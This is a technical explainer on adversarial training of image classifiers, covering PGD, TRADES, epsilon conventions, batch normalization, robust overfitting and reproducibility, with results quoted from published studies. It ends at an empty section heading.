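# Training schedules, epsilon settings and reproducibility in adversarial training of image classifiers

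## Adversarial training and the settings that define a run

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to give an image the same label after small, deliberately chosen changes. Someone who can compute how an ordinary classifier's error responds to each pixel can shift the pixels by amounts a person would not notice and make the classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly. Adversarial training generates these altered images, called adversarial examples, throughout training and fits the network to them with their correct labels. Much later work builds on the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The robustness a paper reports depends on the method and on a dozen or more settings used with it.

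Most controlled experiments on those settings use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing), each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships and frogs. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so adversarial training on it takes much more computation. Experiments often use ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, or Wide ResNets, which keep the shortcuts and put more filters in each layer. WRN-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and ten times the base width. The extra width helps in adversarial training. In the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against a strong attack could learn to predict one fixed class for every image, even where ordinary training gave an accurate classifier.

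### The min-max objective

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The attacker usually knows the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, changes are usually limited in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The size of the limit is called epsilon (ε). When colour values run from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range. Mądry and colleagues use the 0 to 255 scale and write the same limit as 8.

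Their objective puts the attacker inside the training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, x for an image with correct label y, δ for the change to the image, and ℓ for the loss. The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change.

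Nobody can average over all possible images, so in practice the average runs over the n images of the training set. This gives the standard adversarial training loss, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write as a plain sum (dividing by n only rescales it):

$$L_{\mathrm{AT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

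If the inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed change could fool the network on it. For a deep network, nobody can compute that maximum exactly with a reasonable amount of computation. The loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region, and an attack that climbs one may miss a higher one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The peaks lay far apart, but their heights were nearly the same, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This is decent evidence for using the attack to approximate the maximum during training, but weaker evidence that a finished model is safe from every attack, and the team acknowledges that isolated higher peaks could exist.

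To solve the outer problem, adversarial training attacks an image, freezes the result, and then takes an ordinary training step on it. Danskin's theorem justifies this step for smooth functions, because the gradient of the loss at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. However, common networks are not smooth in the required sense, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The justification is therefore partly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues trained this way, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

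### The attack inside the loop

The attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random change δ⁽⁰⁾ within the limit and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each colour value to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same step α. Clipping then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. For example, suppose the limit is 8/255 and a colour value starts with a change of +3/255. If the step is 2/255 and the gradient stays positive, the change grows to 5/255 and then 7/255. The third step would take it to 9/255, so clipping sets it to 8/255. Implementations also keep the altered image within the valid pixel range.

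The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image. Taking more steps allows the attack to adjust as the gradient changes. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 width of the allowed interval, so a pixel value can reach either edge from any starting point.

### One training step

A run consists of tens of thousands of weight updates, each made in the same way. The settings enter at these points:

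1. The program draws a batch of training images. The batch size sets how many, and the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines which ones come together. Most CIFAR-10 code also crops and flips the images at random.
2. It picks a starting change for each image. Some code draws this uniformly from the whole allowed range and some adds only a little Gaussian noise.
3. It runs PGD on the batch with the weights frozen. Epsilon, the step size and the number of steps enter here. So does a less visible choice, the mode of batch normalization. These layers rescale the network's internal signals by a mean and a variance, which come from the current batch in "train" mode and from stored running averages in "eval" mode.
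4. It computes the loss on the altered images and the gradient g of that loss with respect to the weights. The activation function (the nonlinearity between layers) matters at this point, as does label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the others.
5. It updates the weights. In the usual form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the update is

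$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g + d\,\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, v$$

The vector v accumulates past gradients, and the momentum coefficient μ sets how slowly they fade. Weight decay d pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size. The learning rate η scales the whole step, and the learning rate schedule sets how η changes during training.

An epoch is one pass through the training set, which takes 391 updates for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. With a ten-step attack, each update requires eleven gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training. This is consistent with the statement in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower. The extra computation is one reason researchers seldom repeat a run under many settings.

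### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, the best-known alternative to the standard loss. They split the robust error into two parts. An attack can succeed on an image because the network already misclassified it (natural error), or because the network classified it correctly but the image lies within ε of a decision boundary (boundary error). The standard loss does not separate the two, and reducing one can increase the other. In a toy example from the paper, points lie on a line and the two classes alternate in bands of width ε. A classifier that follows the bands perfectly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring band, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, but attacks cannot change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

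TRADES therefore gives each kind of error its own term:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes predictions that shift under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The training attack also changes. It maximizes the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions without using the correct label. At the clean image, both the divergence and its gradient are zero, so the TRADES attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

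The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, is another setting that strongly affects results. In their 2019 experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 44.68% to 50.64% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 87.01% to 81.72%, so a TRADES score is hard to interpret without its β. The loss also depends on the order of the two arguments in the KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) puts the clean prediction first, as above, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked one first.

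### What a reported score refers to

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named evaluation attack, and robust error is 100% minus that. A robust accuracy figure is incomplete without the name of the attack. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy, measured on the same weights at the same epsilon, was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Since a stronger attack can only lower the figure, a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

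A score also depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights from one point in training, is evaluated. In adversarial training the last checkpoint is often worse than an earlier one, whereas in ordinary training it is usually about as good as any. The cause is robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images still rises.

### A complete setting

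In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings used in about twenty published methods, then varied them one at a time from a common default, which is a convenient reference point.

| Setting | Value in the default of Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Data and threat model | CIFAR-10 without extra data; ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 |
| Loss | Standard adversarial training loss |
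| Training attack | PGD, ten steps of 2/255, one random start |
| Batch normalization during the attack | Train mode |
| Batch size | 128 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105 |
| Length | 110 epochs |
| Weight decay | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Activation and labels | ReLU, no label smoothing |
| Checkpoint | The one with the best PGD-10 accuracy |
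| Evaluation attacks | PGD-10 with five restarts; AutoAttack |

The run takes about 43,000 weight updates, and the learning rate stays at 0.1 for roughly the first 90% of them. With these settings, a ResNet-18 reached 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% under PGD-10 (PGD with ten steps) and 48.51% under AutoAttack, a standard evaluation that uses a fixed set of four attacks. WRN-34-10 reached 86.07%, 56.60% and 52.19% on the same measures. These figures date from 2020 and are no guide to the current best scores.

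Two entries have to be inferred. The ten training steps come from the setup of Rice and colleagues, which Pang and colleagues follow. Pang and colleagues name the optimizer in the paragraph describing their default but don't give its momentum coefficient there, though elsewhere they give 0.9 as the usual value. An experienced reader would guess both correctly, but this paper is about overlooked settings, and papers on other subjects tend to leave more to guesswork.

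### Three senses of reproducibility

People who ask whether someone else could get the 53.58% again may have different checks in mind, and the terms for these checks are used inconsistently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes disciplines that use "reproducibility" and "replicability" with opposite meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its own definitions of the two words in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*.

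One way to avoid the confusion is to use the terms methods, results and inferential reproducibility, from *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016). *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) adapted the three terms to machine learning, and they apply to adversarial training with little change.

The narrowest check is to download the released checkpoint, run the named attack and compare the score with the reported one. This fits the current definition of reproducibility in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, which requires an independent group to get the same result using the authors' own files. Methods reproducibility is slightly broader because it also covers rerunning the original training code. A matching score on the released checkpoint rules out a misreported number, but it does not show that anyone could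 train such a model again. If the original attack was weak, rerunning it will also overestimate the model's robustness.

Retraining from the description is a harder test. A second team writes its own code, trains a new model and looks for a similar score, which Bouthillier and colleagues call results reproducibility. The paper has to report every row of the table above, or the second team has to guess. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, lists under-specified training procedures among the reasons why attempts to repeat machine learning results fail. The second team also needs to know how much scores vary between runs, because two runs that differ only in their seed will not score the same. Zhang and colleagues report 50.64%, with a margin of about 0.33 points. With a margin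 that small, a retrained model scoring two points lower would suggest a difference in the recipe, meaning the settings other than the method under study.

The third sense, inferential reproducibility, is about whether a conclusion, such as a finding that method A gives more robust models than method B, still holds under other reasonable settings, such as a different seed, schedule or dataset. Conclusions can easily fail this test even in ordinary training. Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten common architectures on six image datasets with ten seeds each, and found that a ranking based on one seed would often change under another, particularly on the easier datasets. Fixing the seed would have made each ranking repeatable without making it more trustworthy. In adversarial training, Pang and colleagues also found that an ordinary-looking change of settings can outweigh the gain claimed for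 a new method.

Pineau and colleagues instead sort studies by whether the data and the analysis stay the same or change. They call a result "robust" when it holds on the same data under a different analysis, such as a reimplementation. The term is awkward in this field because here "robust" usually refers to resistance to attacks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still relies on the distinction between results and conclusions, and observes that conclusions about which algorithm performs best often change when the experimental settings do.

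A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. A checkpoint may score exactly as reported even though nobody can retrain it from the paper. A second team's models may all score two points lower than reported while method A keeps its lead over method B, and that lead is what matters to someone choosing between the methods.

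## Epsilon and the attack used during training

Anyone retraining a model from its description needs to know epsilon early on, because it sets how hard the training images are and what the final score means. To interpret a value such as 8/255, they also need to know the norm, the scale of the pixel values, and whether the limit applies to the original image or a rescaled copy.

### Norm, pixel scale and place of application

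An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value separately, while an ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Under the common ℓ2 limit of 128/255, or about 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by up to 128/255 or all of them by about 2.3/255 each. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values change by 8/255 at once, which is an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so no formula converts a score under one norm into a score under the other.

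Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained the same large network with the same settings under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 128/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.20% for ℓ∞ and 74.50% for ℓ2. The 17-point gap comes from the threat model, so it does not show that one training method is better than another.

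The scale used to write epsilon causes smaller errors that are easier to miss. Some authors write it as the decimal 0.031, which is about 7.9/255 (0.031 × 255 = 7.905), not 8/255.

The place of application can matter much more. Many programs standardize pixels before the network receives them, by subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s. If a tilde marks the standardized quantities, then

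$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x-m}{s}, \qquad \delta = s\,\tilde{\delta}$$

For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation s is near 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. An attack that limits the standardized change to 8/255 therefore limits the change in the original image to about 2/255 (0.25 × 8/255). To allow the intended 8/255, the standardized limit has to be about 32/255, with a slightly different value for each colour channel because each has its own s.

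| Epsilon as written | Scale of the values it limits | Largest change in the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 255 | 8/255 |
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8/255 |
| 0.031 | 0 to 1 | 7.9/255 |
| 0.03 | 0 to 1 | 7.65/255 |
| 8/255 | −1 to 1 | 4/255 |
| 8/255 | Standardized, s = 0.25 | 2/255 |

The step size needs the same conversion. If a programmer converts epsilon to 32/255 but leaves the step at 2/255, ten steps can change a pixel by at most 20/255 on the standardized scale, or 5/255 in the original image. An attack that starts from the clean image then never reaches the limit of 8/255. If the training and evaluation code share a mistake like this, the model's score will be too high and nothing in the output will look wrong.

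### 0.031 against 8/255

Published results use both 0.031 and 8/255 as epsilon, values that differ by about 1.2%. The original TRADES model appears in the AutoAttack rankings at 0.031, while most of its competitors appear at 8/255. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES at both values on WRN-34-10 with otherwise identical settings. Single runs gave 54.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.031 and 53.80% at 8/255, a gap of 0.84 points. When they repeated each configuration with five seeds, the means were 54.28% (standard deviation 0.24) and 53.94% (0.10), a gap of 0.34 points.

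More than half of the original gap was therefore due to chance. The result at 0.031 was about one and a half standard deviations above the mean for that setting, and the result at 8/255 was about as far below the mean for its setting.

The remaining 0.34 points are probably a real effect, since they are nearly three times the standard error of the difference and about the size one would expect. Pang and colleagues treat epsilon as part of the threat model, so they seem to have changed the training and evaluation limits together. At 8/255, the model's accuracy falls from 85.5% on clean images to 53.9% under attack, an average of 3.9 points for each 1/255. At that rate, the difference of 0.095/255 between the two epsilon values would change accuracy by about 0.37 points. This estimate is crude because accuracy may not fall linearly, but it makes an effect of 0.84 points hard to believe.

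Results from single runs of other configurations vary in the same way. Pang and colleagues trained seven pairs of TRADES models that differ only in epsilon, and the advantage of using 0.031 ranges from −0.32 to +0.84 points. The negative value must come from differences between training runs, because reducing the attack's epsilon on a fixed model cannot lower its true robust accuracy.

A difference of 0.34 points was enough to change a method's rank at the time. In the 2020 results at 8/255 that Pang and colleagues compiled, three earlier methods scored 53.74%, 53.51% and 53.42%. Adding 0.34 points to the lowest score would put it above the other two.

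### Training epsilon and evaluation epsilon

The epsilon used in training doesn't have to equal the epsilon used to test the finished model. A trainer may choose a larger training epsilon so that the network learns from harder images. This should increase robustness at the test epsilon and lower clean accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues raised only the training epsilon when training WRN-28-10 models, first by 10% and then by 20%. They tested every model at 8/255 with a strong combination of attacks built on AutoAttack.

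| Loss | Training epsilon | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Standard | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| Standard | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% |
| TRADES | 9.6/255 | 81.85% | 52.50% |

The first row is a mean over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points in robust accuracy. For each of the other rows, the team trained two models and kept the one that did better on a validation set (images held out from training and testing). Keeping the better of two runs adds a little over half a standard deviation on average, or about 0.13 points here, so it cannot account for gains of 0.85 and 1.01 points. The 0.16-point difference between 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 is too small to rank those two settings. Clean accuracy doesn't fall steadily either, but it varied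 more across the ten baseline runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

TRADES leads the standard loss by 1.11 points when both use the same training epsilon, but by only 0.10 when the standard loss is trained at 9.6/255. A reader who knows only that both models were robust "at 8/255" could easily credit the loss function for a gain that a slightly larger training epsilon can also produce.

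A fair comparison also tunes the training epsilon for TRADES, but Gowal and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether this helps. Their main text says that TRADES does not get similar improvements from a larger epsilon. In their appendix, however, TRADES gains 0.89 points at 8.8/255, about as much as the standard loss did, and its lead returns to 0.99 points when each loss is used at its best training epsilon. The statement in the main text better fits their other experiments, which added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data. There, the standard loss gained at most 0.36 points from a larger epsilon, and TRADES lost 0.81 points at 9.6/255. Whether TRADES is the better method therefore also depends on the rest of the training setup.

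### The share of attacked images in each batch

Standard adversarial training computes the loss on an attacked version of every training image, but some programs attack only part of each batch and leave the rest clean. The share of images attacked interacts with the training epsilon, because both control how much the attack influences the weights.

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the training epsilon together with the share of adversarial examples in training. They tested five epsilons with ten shares, from 10% to 100%, on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), and trained every combination ten times. The evaluation epsilon stayed fixed at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN.

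In a search over these settings, the most robust MNIST model was trained with 86% of images attacked at an epsilon of 0.49, and the most robust SVHN model with 48% attacked at 0.049. Both training epsilons were more than 60% above the corresponding evaluation epsilons, a far larger excess than Gowal and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

The SVHN results also show that the last small gain in robustness can come with a large loss of clean accuracy. The most robust setting reached 40.0% accuracy under PGD and 70.9% on clean images. Training with 22% of images attacked at an epsilon of 0.032 gave 38.3% under PGD and 85.6% on clean images, which is 1.7 points lower and 14.7 points higher, respectively. Both the share of attacked images and the training epsilon changed, so the share alone can't explain the difference.

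Duesterwald and colleagues found that robustness fell sharply when they attacked every training image at a high epsilon. They attribute this to their small networks and point out that another group had trained a wider network on SVHN with every image attacked at an epsilon of 0.047. They conclude that no single setting suits all models and datasets, and the broad differences between MNIST and SVHN support this. The finer peaks and valleys in their plots are less certain, because they measured only five epsilons and used cubic interpolation between them.

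### Steps and step size

The number of attack steps K and the step size α determine how far the training attack can move a colour value. Their product, Kα, is the greatest distance it can travel, and comparing that with epsilon is a quick check on any published recipe:

- If Kα is less than ε, the attack can't get to the limit even from the clean image.
- If Kα lies between ε and 2ε, it can reach either edge from the clean image, but a value that starts near one edge can't reach the other.
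- If Kα is at least 2ε, it can cross the whole allowed region from any start.

The default CIFAR-10 attack, with ten steps of 2/255, passes the strictest of these tests because it can cross the whole region. Rice and colleagues use two other common attacks that can reach the limit from the clean image, with a little to spare, but cannot cross the region. For ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, they take ten steps of 15/255 within a radius of 128/255, so the steps total 150/255 and the region is 256/255 across. For ℓ∞ training on ImageNet, they take five steps of 0.9/255 at an epsilon of 4/255, so the steps total 4.5/255 and the region is 8/255 wide.

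An attack that can cross the region may still be weak. At ε = 8/255, two steps of 8/255 could cross it, but the attack could correct its direction only once. Gowal and colleagues varied the number of steps on CIFAR-10, again testing at 8/255. The travel column below is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Steps | Step size | Total travel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
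| 1 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 10/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 14.3/255 | 86.32% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 17.9/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 16 | 0.007 | 28.6/255 | 85.90% | 51.31% |

Gowal and colleagues conclude that stronger training attacks give more robust models, with diminishing returns. That seems right for the combined effect of more steps and a greater total distance travelled, but the experiment can't separate the two. Between two and four steps, the distance stays at 10/255 and robust accuracy barely changes. Between four and eight steps, both increase, and robust accuracy rises by 2.14 points according to their table, though their text gives 2.59. A run with eight steps of 1.25/255 would have kept the distance at 10/255 and helped separate the two effects. The single-step result belongs to a separate problem,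 the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training.

Increasing the number of attack steps from ten to sixteen raises the number of gradient computations per weight update from eleven to seventeen and improves robust accuracy by about half a point. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps, unless done with special care, often produces networks with obfuscated gradients. Weak attacks fail on such a network because its gradients are useless to them, but the network is still vulnerable to strong attacks.

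Even this careful study gives two different step sizes for its baseline. The description of the set-up gives ten steps of 2/255 (0.0078), but the comparison of step counts lists the same ten-run baseline with a step of 0.007. Ten steps of either size can cross the region, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on the score, but someone rewriting the code would have to choose one.

### The random start

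The TRADES code and the code of Rice and colleagues start PGD differently. TRADES adds Gaussian noise to the clean image, while Rice and colleagues add noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Pang and colleagues list this among three differences between the two implementations, along with weight decay and the batch normalization mode. They attribute a gap of about 5 points in robust accuracy to such differences in settings, but they don't test the starting point separately, so its contribution is unknown.

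The choice of starting point is likely to matter more for short attacks than for the usual ten-step attack, although none of these studies measured this. An attack that can cross the whole region can reach every edge from any starting point. The two-step and four-step attacks above can travel only 10/255 at an epsilon of 8/255, so a value must start above −2/255 to reach the upper edge. With a uniform start, 37.5% of values begin below that, whereas nearly all values can reach the edge from a start close to the clean image.

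### Batch normalization mode

At test time, batch normalization runs in eval mode and uses its stored averages. During training, the passes that build the attack can run in either eval mode or train mode. The choice changes the network used to compute the attack. In train mode, each pass also updates the stored averages, so with a ten-step attack, ten of every eleven updates come from images the attack has not finished altering.

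Rice et al. and Mądry et al. used train mode, while the TRADES code uses eval mode. Pang et al. compared the two modes on six networks with the standard loss.

| Network | Clean, train mode | Clean, eval mode | AutoAttack, train mode | AutoAttack, eval mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 83.48% | 48.51% | 48.75% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 84.11% | 48.72% | 48.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 86.33% | 51.58% | 51.24% |
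| GoogleNet | 83.97% | 85.26% | 48.73% | 48.83% |
| DPN26 | 83.67% | 84.56% | 48.50% | 48.30% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 87.38% | 52.19% | 51.93% |

Eval mode raised clean accuracy on all six networks, by between 0.89 and 1.91 points. Robust accuracy rose on three networks and fell on three, by at most 0.34 points, which is close to the variation between seeds. Results for TRADES models were similar. On a ResNet-18, for example, eval mode raised clean accuracy from 80.23% to 81.45% and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.1 points.

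Pang and colleagues argue that the gain comes from the stored averages, which the model uses at test time and which the unfinished attacks blur in train mode. This is plausible, but their comparison also changes the gradients that the attack follows. A run that used batch statistics for the attack without updating the stored averages would separate the two explanations.

Pang and colleagues ultimately recommend eval mode for CIFAR-10, but most of their experiments use train mode by default, so someone who copies their settings could end up with either. As Gowal and colleagues point out, train mode also makes the attack depend on the batch size, because the batch supplies the statistics used to build the attacked images.

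### Changing the attack as training proceeds

Some recipes start with a weak attack and strengthen it over time. One version, epsilon warm-up, raises epsilon from zero to its full value so that the network can learn from easier images first. Pang and colleagues raised epsilon linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 of their 110 epochs and found little effect. With warm-up, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to between 48.17% and 48.48% on ResNet-18, and from 52.19% to between 51.70% and 52.06% on WRN-34-10. Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

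All six warm-up runs scored below their baselines under AutoAttack, so warm-up may slightly reduce robustness. The evidence is weak, because each setting was run only once and the differences were at most half a point. One might expect a small effect from this design, since the network still trains at full epsilon for at least 90 epochs. The results are less informative about short runs, where a 15-epoch warm-up could take up half the training.

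Stopping the attack early weakens it separately for each image. In friendly adversarial training, a method from 2020, PGD stops soon after the network misclassifies the image instead of continuing to raise the loss. A tolerance sets how many more steps PGD may take after the misclassification, and the method increases this tolerance at chosen epochs. Pang and colleagues tested three schedules for the tolerance on two networks.

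| Network | Attack during training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | All ten steps | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | Tolerance up at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Tolerance up at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| ResNet-18 | Tolerance up at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| WRN-34-10 | All ten steps | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
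| WRN-34-10 | Tolerance up at epochs 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | Tolerance up at epochs 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
| WRN-34-10 | Tolerance up at epochs 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

On ResNet-18, the 40 and 100 schedule raises clean accuracy by 4 points. It lowers accuracy by 0.4 points under PGD-10 and by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Every early-stopping run lost between 1.9 and 2.8 points under AutoAttack, so the loss from this setting looks very small when evaluated with PGD-10 and fairly large when evaluated with AutoAttack.

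The loss may also depend on the rest of the training setup. The official friendly adversarial training model, also a WRN-34-10, scored 53.51% under AutoAttack, well above the three WRN-34-10 runs here, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.52%.

### An ImageNet radius with three values

The travel check can help when a paper gives inconsistent values for epsilon. In the March 2020 preprint of their study of robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues continued training a released ImageNet model under an ℓ2 threat model. They give its radius as 76/255 (about 0.30) in their tables of results, 128/255 (about 0.50) in the discussion of early stopping, and 3 in the appendix on experimental details. The largest value is about ten times the smallest. Both 76/255 and 128/255 remain in the main text of the version published at ICML in July 2020.

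The appendix of the preprint also gives the attack, which takes seven steps of size 0.5. With a radius of 0.30, a single step would be longer than the radius, so an attack from the clean image would reach the boundary on its first step. With a radius of 0.50, one step would equal the radius. With a radius of 3, the seven steps total 3.5, which is 0.58 times the region's diameter of 6. The same ratio is 0.59 for the team's ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 for their ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet, so 3 looks like the radius they used. Since 3 equals 765/255, the figure 76/255 may have lost a digit, though that is a guess.

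The mix-up matters most when comparing scores. Rice and colleagues report a best robust error of 63.0% for this model. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, a radius of 3 moves each colour value by about 2/255, and a radius of 0.30 moves it by about 0.2/255. An error of 63.0% would be much worse against the smaller change. The paper's argument depends less on the radius, because it is based on the rise in error from 63.0% to 94.8% as training continued under the same attack.

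## Number of epochs and choice of checkpoint

Because of robust overfitting, the best checkpoint of an adversarial training run may come halfway through and have a robust accuracy 8 percentage points higher than the last one's. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of epochs alone which checkpoint was tested.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues coined the term "robust overfitting" in 2020, after repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues on a Wide ResNet at ε = 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test images under PGD-10 fell to its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs.

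Robust training error kept falling throughout, and clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Someone watching only the training loss or the clean accuracy would not have noticed a problem.

The team found the same pattern on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Norm | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise in points |
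|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows need more caution than the others because both runs continued from released models. Rice and colleagues had no logs for the ℓ∞ model, so its total number of epochs is unknown. Its robust error started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% with further training, and only then rose. The final figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. These runs show that too much training can make an ImageNet model much worse, but they are poor evidence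 of how large the effect would be in a normal training run.

Robust error can start to rise before the first cut in the learning rate, as it did on SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. In the ℓ2 run on that dataset, the rise began after only nine epochs. A larger network doesn't prevent the rise either. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error to 41.8% and the final one to 48.8%, which still leaves a gap of 7 points.

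*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 models trained at epsilon values of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, and reports that robust overfitting is fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger values. A stopping point that works at one epsilon may therefore be a bad choice at another.

### Which checkpoint a score describes

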